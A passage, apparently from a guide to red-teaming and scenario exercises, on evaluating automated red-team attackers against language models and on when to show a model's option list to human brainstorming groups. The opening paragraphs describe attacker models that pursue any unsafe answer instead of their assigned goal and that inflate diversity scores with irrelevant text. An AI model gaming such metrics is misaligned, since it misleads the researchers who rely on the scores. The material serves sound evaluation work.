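For finding weaknesses, seven times the diversity is worth some loss of success. But the success rate counts any unsafe answer. Beutel and colleagues found that their multi-step attackers achieved the specific goal they were given only 3% of the time. The attackers had mostly tried to produce any unsafe answer, regardless of the goal.

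The diversity score can mislead too. An attacker can raise it by adding irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues penalised long attacks. In another method they tested, the attacks scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same to a human reader. A person should sort a sample of the successful attacks into kinds before anyone reports that an automated red team has covered the range of possible attacks. Attacks from early in training are also worth saving, because the attacker may later stop using those approaches.

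### When to bring a model into a session

The main danger in a human session is that the group sees a model's list before coming up with its own ideas. Govers advises that during early brainstorming a model should offer hints rather than solutions, and should step in only when a group is stuck on one idea or has run out of ideas. Later, the model can help organise and refine what people have produced. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, recommend giving people material from a model at the start, so that they don't waste time listing obvious risks. But they did not test starting without this material, so their experiment is no reason to reject Govers's advice.

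An organiser can use a model freely where the players won't see the results, for example to suggest professions for the guest list or to try out the scenario. The model can also list options for the session, but an expert should remove the impossible ones and the facilitator should then keep the list out of the players' sight.

In the two-hour plan described earlier, the best time to use the model's list is around minute 60, after the two groups have developed their own options. While they compare lists, the facilitator can look for kinds of option that appear only on the model's list and turn up to three of them into questions.

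| Option on the model's list | Question for the players |
|---|---|
| Volunteers carry water to people who cannot leave home | Who can't get to a tanker truck? |
| Police ask job websites to remove the agents' adverts | What could the agents pay someone to do? |
| Hospitals send patients who need dialysis to another region | Which patients need the most water? |

A question directs the group's attention without supplying the answer, so the players may come up with something better than the model did. If they have found nothing after five minutes, the facilitator can read out the model's option. A group that gets stuck before minute 60 can have one question early. The notetaker should mark every option that began with a hint, because otherwise it will look like the players' own idea.

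Models can also do some of the dull work, such as finding likely duplicates among the written options. A person should check the result, since a model may merge two options that use similar words but would fail for different reasons.

Nobody has tested this timing. An organiser with enough teams could give some the model's list at the start, others the questions at minute 60, and the rest no help. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of 5 options between any two of these conditions would take about 69 teams in total. The analyst should also compare the teams' lists with one another, because a model could help every team and still leave them all with the same ideas.
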